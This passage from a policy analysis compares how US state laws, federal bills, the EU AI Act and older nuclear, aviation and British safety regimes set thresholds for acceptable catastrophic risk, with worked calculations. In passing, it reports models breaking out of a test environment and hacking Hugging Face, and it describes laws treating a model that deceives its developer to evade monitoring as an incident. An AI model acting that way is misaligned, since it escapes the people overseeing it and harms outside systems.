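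A company could bind itself to a numerical limit. If its framework promised to keep the risk of such an attack below one in 10,000 a year, exceeding that figure would violate SB 53, which penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The same rule gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, since a vague promise is harder to break. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had stated a probability it would accept, and the law therefore does little to change this.

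SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can count without reaching the 50-person figure. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy) counts if it injures even one person. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

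The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the large category. A company that saved $5 million by skipping a safeguard would still gain $4 million after paying the maximum fine for one violation. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first find out about the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The objection seems largely right, because the law requires no independent audit. The law does, however, protect employees who report dangers and require large developers to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

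### New York's bar on unreasonable risk

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by forbidding a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

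A bar of this kind can make it illegal to release a dangerous model even if the developer is honest about the danger. The developer with the 3% estimate would satisfy a disclosure duty by publishing it, but under the original RAISE Act, the attorney general could have used the same document as evidence that the release was illegal, even if nobody had been hurt. The bar was an acceptance criterion without a numerical limit. A court would have had to decide whether 3% was unreasonable, and whether 0.03% was, with no more guidance than under ordinary negligence law.

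Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

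The amendments to New York's RAISE Act appear to have removed its ban on unreasonable risk. They replaced much of the act with California's text, which contains no such ban, though MultiState notes that they kept several of New York's own provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies to prepare for "transparency obligations", including a safety framework that they review at least once a year.

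New York remains stricter than California in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A specialised office may become better than a general prosecutor at questioning a developer's risk assessment, but the act sets no probability that the office could compare the assessment with. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

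### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026, after the state Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's figures for computation, revenue, casualties and damage. Its penalties match New York's, and developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred.

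The main addition is an annual audit. A company must hire an independent auditor with experience of frontier AI safety from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from the other two states, neither of which requires independent audits. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

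The audit addresses much of the complaint about relying on whistleblowers, but only for compliance. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the act and whether its internal controls are adequate for meeting them. Suppose a developer's framework permits release whenever a model scores below 60% on a test of biological knowledge. The auditor can establish that the model scored 55% and that nobody tampered with the test, but the act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model with that score is safe enough.

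California legislators have proposed giving private assessors a larger role. The 2025 text of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. An organisation would have had to show that its plan would ensure acceptable mitigation of risk, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injuries. The bill gave no figure for "acceptable", so in practice the certifiers would have proposed the standard for the attorney general to approve. The 2025 text of Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules on their independence, but it left the acceptable level of risk to other laws.

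### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan used a similar idea in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that followed their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan attributed her support for the draft to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

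The bill's July text keeps the figures of 10^26 operations, 50 people and $1 billion. It adds two tiers of company, based on the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Since a company has to meet both tests, one that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would be in neither tier. Officials could raise these cutoffs and the compute threshold but could not lower them, which is odd for the compute threshold because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

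Large developers would need an annual audit like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards meet this standard if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

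This definition makes probability part of the test, but as one side of a cost-benefit comparison and not as a ceiling. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A model with benefits of $50 billion a year could carry a risk of up to 5% a year, since

0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion.

A model with benefits of $5 billion could carry a risk of only 0.5%. A fixed limit would treat both models alike, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow more risk from a more useful product. Many people would accept that for a model that cured diseases, but it is harder to defend to people who would bear the risk and receive little of the benefit. The developer would also have an incentive to forecast large benefits, and the forecast may be as hard to check as the risk.

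The FRONTIER definition can also be weaker than reasonable care. Suppose the $50 billion model has a 1% yearly risk, for an expected loss of $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $5 billion in expected losses, so the Hand test would require it. The FRONTIER definition would not, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk.

The bill fines developers up to $1 million per violation per day for failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the government, but not merely for failing the test. The verifier reports at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The standard of acceptable risk binds verifiers more directly than developers, because a verifier can lose its licence if models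 it approved turn out not to meet the standard.

The government could stop a model only if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The commerce secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without waiting for a judge's approval and, in urgent cases, without warning the company. After the period for a hearing, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days at a time, and a court could review that order. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

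The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A 1% yearly chance of killing a million people is 10,000 expected deaths a year, but few people would call that disaster imminent. Read literally, the definition would still allow the order, because the risk is already present. A court might instead require signs that a catastrophe was about to happen, in which case the order could not be used to prevent the rare, very large accidents for which other industries set numerical limits.

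The reporting rules are much broader than the power to intervene. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the government would learn of many incidents but could still act only on large ones. That may be a sensible first step, because frequent reports of small failures would give regulators some of the data they need to estimate the probability of large ones.

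The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced in 2023, would have made federal agencies follow the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework advises organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate but does not prescribe an amount, so the bill would not have set a numerical limit either.

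### Anthropic's AEGIS draft and its critics

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave congressional offices its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, based on its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework urges developers to test their models against four categories of "Enumerated Risk" and publish summaries. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that under the bill the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

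Under AEGIS, independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register would examine the models, and the developers could pay them. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to notify the department. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the department would then have to bring its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model. The government would bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the secretary issue the order first and defend it afterwards.

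Critics objected to the size of the figures. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited the summer's incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He argued that it would not have triggered the thresholds, because it fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it.

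Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law. He said it does not absolve companies of liability for smaller harms or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the figures. Mowshowitz seems to have overstated his case on the Hugging Face incident, because Cimino says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The government would have learned of the intrusion but could not have blocked the model on that basis alone.

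Cimino is right about the origin of the figures, but the two texts use them differently. In SB 53, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion mainly determine which risks a company has to assess and write about, so setting them high leaves some lesser dangers undescribed. In AEGIS, they determine when the government may stop a model, so a high threshold means that a model expected to kill 40 people stays available. Legislators who thought 50 a reasonable threshold for assessing and reporting risks need not think it reasonable for stopping a model.

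The reply about smaller harms is stronger on compensation than on prevention. Victims could still sue after an accident, and Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law. But the press accounts also say that no other federal agency could suspend a model. This seems to conflict with Cimino's statement about other tools, unless the restriction covers only suspensions for catastrophic risk, as a similar clause in the FRONTIER Act does. Anthropic had recently experienced such a suspension, when export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models from 12 June until 1 July.

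Critics and Anthropic also disagree about how quickly the government should be able to block a model. Cimino compares this power with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and argues that courts should guard against abuse. Mowshowitz answers that those hazards are ordinary in size, while a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. The case for acting first seems stronger for a release of model weights, which nobody can undo, than for a service that the developer can switch off within minutes.

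### The laws and bills compared

The severity figures are now nearly uniform. The texts differ far more in who checks the developer and what happens afterwards.

| Law or bill | Severity figure | Probability figure | Who checks | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | None ("foreseeable and material") | State officials; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
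| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | None | Independent auditor every year from 2028; state officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | As in California | None (benefits must outweigh risk) | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day; suspension if catastrophic risk is imminent |
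| AEGIS draft | As in California | None ("imminent") | Evaluators on a federal register; Commerce Department | Suspension by a federal judge |

A legislature could easily add a probability to the definition by replacing "foreseeable and material risk" with "a risk greater than one in 10,000 a year". In SB 53, that would change only which risks a developer had to describe. To create a limit, the legislature would also have to forbid releases whose risk exceeds that figure, as New York's original bar did for unreasonable risk, and assign someone to check the estimate, as the FRONTIER Act does.

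### After the November 2026 elections

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor AEGIS had become law by December 2026. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new, Democratic-controlled Congress.

The change in control matters most for state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, which make up most of the three state laws. AEGIS would also override some state rules in these areas, although Cimino promised to narrow that part. Democrats had resisted such provisions even in the minority, and Mowshowitz argued before the election that safety advocates had no reason to accept the old compromise when power in Congress was about to shift. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to overcome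 a Senate filibuster.

SB 53 remains in force. From 1 January 2027, large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois. The Illinois duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, so a federal law passed in 2027 could displace the audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

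## What European Union law requires of risk estimates and acceptance criteria

The three American state laws set no standard of acceptable risk that a model must meet before release. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does make acceptable risk a condition of selling certain AI systems, and a code of practice under the Act calls for developers of the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of harm before release. Neither the Act nor the code specifies an acceptable probability of harm. The provider, the company that puts the AI on the market, first decides what is acceptable, and officials can question the decision afterwards.

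### Article 9 and high-risk systems

The Act calls a system "high-risk" if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants or ranking emergency calls, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the provision as amended to July 2026, requires providers to manage the risks of these systems throughout their life. Providers must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must then adopt measures so that the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Before selling a system, they must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance.

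Such a test threshold is not a limit on risk. Suppose a provider of software that ranks emergency calls decides in advance that the software may give low priority to at most 1% of life-threatening calls. In a test on 5,000 such calls, it misranks 40, or 0.8%, and passes. At that rate, a region with 20,000 life-threatening calls a year could expect 160 to be misranked. If human dispatchers catch three-quarters of them, 40 callers a year wait too long for an ambulance. Somebody still has to judge whether 40 delays are acceptable. Article 9 doesn't mention comparisons with existing practice either, so it is unclear how much it would help the provider to show that dispatchers working alone would have delayed 60 callers.

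Article 9 does not specify who sets the test thresholds or judges the residual risk. In practice the provider does both, because it runs the risk management process and, for most of the listed uses, certifies its own compliance. National authorities can investigate later.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach to acceptability in the Commission's draft unworkable. The draft required that providers judge "any" residual risk acceptable. The article favoured amendments to add reasonableness, cost–benefit considerations, more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators. The final text follows only part of this advice. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but it does not require the judgment of acceptability to be reasonable. It also requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible",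 which, read literally, is stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost.

A harmonised standard could supply some of the missing detail. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a set of AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

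Even a finished standard may not set a numerical limit on risk. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, leaves each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. An AI standard has to cover uses as different as marking exams and ranking emergency calls, so a single limit would make little sense.

The postponement became law in July 2026 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 9 will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A recital in the text from the Council of the EU adds that stakeholders needed clearer guidance on compliance, and describes the changes as leaving the level of protection intact. However, the changes allow the emergency-call provider to sell its software until December 2027 without judging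 the residual risk under Article 9.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify the Commission when they develop such a model, even if they intend to release it as open source.

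The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. It contains no test of acceptable risk, whereas Article 9 contains an open-ended one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) provides a test for these providers, as part of a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts.

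A provider can rely on the Code to show compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard replaces it. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Meta, for example, declined to sign when the Code came out. Companies that sign promise to release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

### From risk model to release decision

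A signatory to the Code first identifies the systemic risks from its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the company writes scenarios and builds a risk model, which traces the steps by which the AI model could lead to harm. Its methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. This is more demanding than a negligence standard based on what competitors do, though officials may find the state of the art harder to establish.

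The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be quantitative, such as a 1–2% chance of €100–500 million in damage, but it can also be semi-quantitative or qualitative, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high impact". Ratings in words avoid false precision when a company has little evidence. However, the Code requires the company to determine whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. A company can combine probabilities at least roughly, but it has no way to add up three ratings of "moderate" and one of "low".

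To decide what is acceptable, the company divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. A company may add risk estimates to a tier's definition. For the four compulsory risks, however, it may not replace capabilities with a probability, so it cannot rely on a numerical risk threshold alone under the Code. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

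The company must apply the tiers with a safety margin that allows for the model improving after testing, tests missing some of what the model can do, and people getting around safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

The company may proceed if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. It must justify its decision in detail in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

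The AI Office does not approve the model in advance. The company must send the report by the day of release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version by that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain the justification. In most cases independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has looked for qualified ones and found none.

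### A worked example: help with cyberattacks

A template safety framework by METR, based on a draft of the Code, places a model in the unacceptable tier for cyber offence if it can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously. Suppose a provider tests for this with simulated break-ins at well-defended companies, and places a model in the tier if it completes at least 50% of them without human help. The provider will release a model in that tier only if safeguards keep it to less than a 1% chance per year of enabling an attack that costs more than €500 million.

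The new model completes 44% of the break-ins. Users have given the provider's earlier models better tools after release, which raised their scores by up to ten percentage points. The provider therefore adds a ten-point margin, bringing the score to 54%, and treats the model as having reached the tier.

Next it estimates the risk without safeguards. It expects 80 criminal groups a year to try to use the model against large companies. It assumes that the model's help would turn failure into success for one group in 20, and that one successful attack in 100 would cost more than €500 million. Multiplying gives

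80 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.04 such attacks a year, or a chance of roughly 4%.

Refusal training and account monitoring would leave 16 groups able to use the model, which reduces the chance to 0.8%, below the 1% limit. But criminals may find ways around the safeguards, so the provider has decided to require an estimate of no more than 0.5%, half the limit. Because the model doesn't meet that requirement, the provider restricts the most powerful cyber functions to security firms whose identity it has checked. It now expects six groups to get past the safeguards, which lowers the chance to 0.3%, and releases the model.

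The provider chose almost every number in this calculation. The AI Office can contest those choices, but it has firmer grounds for some objections than for others.

| Step | What the provider chose | What the AI Office could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Criminal groups attacking large companies | The omission of an obvious scenario, such as an attack on a power grid |
| Estimate | 80 groups, one in 20 helped, one attack in 100 very costly | Figures that conflict with incident data, or outdated methods |
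| Tier | 50% of simulated break-ins | A test that is unreliable or much easier than real attacks |
| Limit | 1% a year for damage above €500 million | A weak justification, though there is no official figure for comparison |
| Margin | Ten points on the test, half the limit on the estimate | A margin smaller than past errors |
| Decision | Release with restricted cyber functions | A release that breaks the provider's own criteria |

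The provider could also have avoided most of the arithmetic by rating an extremely costly attack as "unlikely" with "high" impact and arguing that its safeguards made the risk acceptable. The Code permits this, but the AI Office could not then dispute the provider's assumption about the number of criminal groups, because the provider would not have stated one.

### The Commission's powers over providers

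The Commission's power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act to request measures from providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission may request safeguards. It may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Oddly, the clause on bringing a provider into compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models more widely, and not to Article 55. The Commission may therefore have to evaluate a model before it can request better safeguards against a systemic risk.

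The fines are much larger than California's. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code. It must also share its preliminary findings and hear the provider before deciding. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The power to fine has little or no track record, given these steps and the date it took effect.

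The EU's rules on risk estimates and acceptance criteria are likely to work best against companies that conceal information or ignore their own criteria. The Commission can fine a provider for supplying misleading information without deciding how much risk is too much. It would have a harder case against a provider that openly accepted a 10% yearly chance of an attack causing €500 million in damage and followed every other step of the Code. The Commission could argue that the provider had failed to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires, but the provider could answer that the law sets no figure and that it had justified its own.

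The AI Office also needs staff who can challenge a developer's risk model. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raised the threshold or otherwise narrowed the group of providers covered, each report would probably receive less scrutiny.

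### Company criteria or an official number

Critics can fairly complain that the European approach lets companies decide how strict their own rules are. Two providers with equally dangerous models could set limits of 0.1% and 10%, and both could claim to follow the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but considers it critical that they choose it in advance, so that they can't adjust it to suit a model they are about to release. This constrains providers only partly, because a company may update its framework between models if it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

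The usual argument against official numbers is that they would be premature. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a numerical limit alone to decide whether a company may release a model. In the cyberattack example, as in the hospital one, a different guess about how much the model helps criminals could reverse the decision.

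Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable, and do not conclude that companies should set the limits indefinitely. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The Code already has capability tiers, but it has no public numerical risk limit to guide where they are set.

Poor risk estimates are therefore a strong reason against an automatic ban above a certain number, but a weaker reason against an official reference figure. The Commission could, for example, publish the yearly probability of a €500 million cyberattack that it considers acceptable, and ask each provider to explain how its tiers and margins keep the risk below that. A provider with poor evidence could give a wide range of estimates. The AI Office could then compare providers, and one that preferred a limit of 10% would have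 to justify the difference. The duty to mitigate would still have to apply to risks below the figure.

The Commission could add such a figure when it revises the Code, which the lead drafters suggested reviewing about every two years. EU law already contains an indicative numerical criterion for acceptable risk in its rules on automated driving.

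## How nuclear power, aviation and automated driving set numerical limits

The EU's rules on automated driving suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used similar figures for decades. In each industry, officials started from a risk the public already faced and set the limit at or below that level. They rarely decide a case on the number alone, and most treat it as a guide alongside engineering rules and a general duty to reduce risk.

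### Aviation: one in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation's limit of one in a billion (10^-9) per flight-hour goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft manufacturers, recounts how British officials arrived at it. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. All the systems on an aircraft together could therefore cause at most

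10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 severe accidents per flight-hour.

Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The officials instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight-hour.

The officials assumed the figure of 100 rather than counting. If an aircraft had 300 such failure conditions and each just met the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the officials intended. The FAA still kept the numbers because aircraft certified under them and the engineering rules have had an acceptable safety record.

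Less serious failures may happen more often.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 |

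A manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, assigns each failure to a category and shows that it is rare enough for that category. Suppose 2,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 150 million hours in all. A catastrophic failure with a probability of 10^-9 per hour would happen 0.15 times on average. This fits the FAA's verbal standard, under which nobody should expect the failure during the entire life of the fleet.

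Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, so a manufacturer can't rely on one extremely reliable part. If experience shows that a failure happens, the manufacturer can't excuse it by citing a calculated probability of 10^-9.

The FAA also leaves some hazards out of the calculation. It exempts certain evacuation equipment because so many circumstances can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probability. Manufacturers must instead provide particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability. For complex software, which nobody can test in every state, the FAA accepts a disciplined process of specifying, checking and testing the design, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more dangerous. The limit of 10^-9 therefore works best for physical parts that wear out or break at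 a measurable rate.

### American nuclear power: a thousandth of everyday risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. As the NRC describes them, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from a nuclear plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

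Other accidents killed about five in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first goal came to

0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005 a year, or one in two million.

Cancer killed about two in 1,000 people a year, and 0.1% of that gave a goal of one in 500,000. The choice of 0.1% was a value judgment that no calculation could have settled, and many industry commenters had argued for 1%.

The goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced which improvements regulators required at existing plants. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as an unusual case in which officials use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate, rather than applying the thresholds directly to each decision.

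NRC staff also use a simpler benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, the overheating and melting of a reactor's fuel. Estimating that frequency does not require assumptions about wind or evacuation speed. It is also easier to compare with experience, because a core can melt without killing anyone.

### British limits and ALARP

Britain's numerical limits grew out of a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the authorities explain what levels of risk they considered tolerable. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), many experts believed the numbers were too uncertain and too hard for the public to grasp, and others thought a public discussion would only provoke objections. The HSE published its answer anyway in 1988, arguing that people should have an accurate account of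 the risks.

The HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 from an industrial activity is unacceptable, whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The upper limit is one in 1,000 for workers, whose jobs partly compensate them for the risk.

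The HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it for the sake of some benefit, as long as somebody is controlling it properly. It set the lower boundary at one in a million because that is very small compared with the overall risk of death, which averages about one in 100 a year over a lifetime. Gas explosions, fires and carbon monoxide poisoning killed about one in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, and most people used gas without worrying about it.

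The HSE combined three approaches because it saw a weakness in each. A fixed ceiling protects individuals from bearing a large risk for other people's benefit, but can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids waste, but sets no upper limit on risk. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and could require a furniture maker to install clean rooms designed for making medicines. Under the combined approach, the ceiling applies first, ALARP applies to risks below it, and operators must follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates.

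Suppose that 2,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a one-in-50,000 yearly chance of dying in an accident there. That is within the tolerable region. It comes to 0.04 expected deaths a year, or 1.2 over 30 years. A containment wall would halve the risk and so prevent 0.6 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall is worth

0.6 × £2 million = £1.2 million.

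The operator could refuse to build a £2 million wall under an ordinary cost–benefit test, but would have to build it under ALARP because £2 million is not grossly more than £1.2 million. The operator could probably refuse if the wall cost £20 million. British law does not fix the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so costs between £2 million and £20 million are open to argument.

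British law requires risk to be reduced so far as is reasonably practicable, and the numerical limits are guidelines. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), says that its risk framework "has no legal status". Inspectors use the framework to decide where to concentrate. The draft uses boundaries of one in 10,000 and one in a million for an individual's yearly risk of death from nuclear accidents.

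An operator whose plant's estimated risk is above the upper boundary may continue operating only if it can show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should then seek a plan to reduce the risk, and otherwise consider shutting down the plant. If the estimated risk is below the lower boundary and the estimate is credible, inspectors stop seeking improvements.

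The HSE acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better. Even in construction, about one worker in 21,000 died in 1999–2000, well below the limit of one in 1,000. In practice, ALARP and good practice usually determine how far companies must reduce risk.

### Estimating rare accidents with fault trees and event trees

Severe accidents are too rare for an operator to find out whether it meets such limits by counting deaths. Engineers instead calculate the probability of a severe accident from smaller failures that they can count. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as a loss of backup power, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial problem and works forwards through the safeguards, branching according to whether each one works.

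Suppose that a nuclear plant needs electricity to cool its reactor. If the grid fails, either of two diesel generators can supply enough. Each generator fails to start one time in 50. If those failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of

1/50 × 1/50 = 0.0004.

The generators also share a fuel supply, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that contaminated fuel stops both. Either route leads to a loss of backup power, so the fault tree adds them:

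0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014.

(Strictly, the sum double-counts the tiny chance that both happen at once.)

The event tree starts when the grid fails, which happens once in ten years. Backup power then fails with a probability of 0.0014. Even so, staff manage to restore electricity before the core overheats four times in five. Core damage requires every safeguard to fail, so its frequency is

0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.2 = 0.000028 a year, or about once in 36,000 years.

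An analyst who overlooked the shared fuel would have found once in 125,000 years. A single flood could make an even larger difference. Suppose that once in 5,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and drowns both generators, and that staff then fail to restore power half the time. This sequence alone has a frequency of

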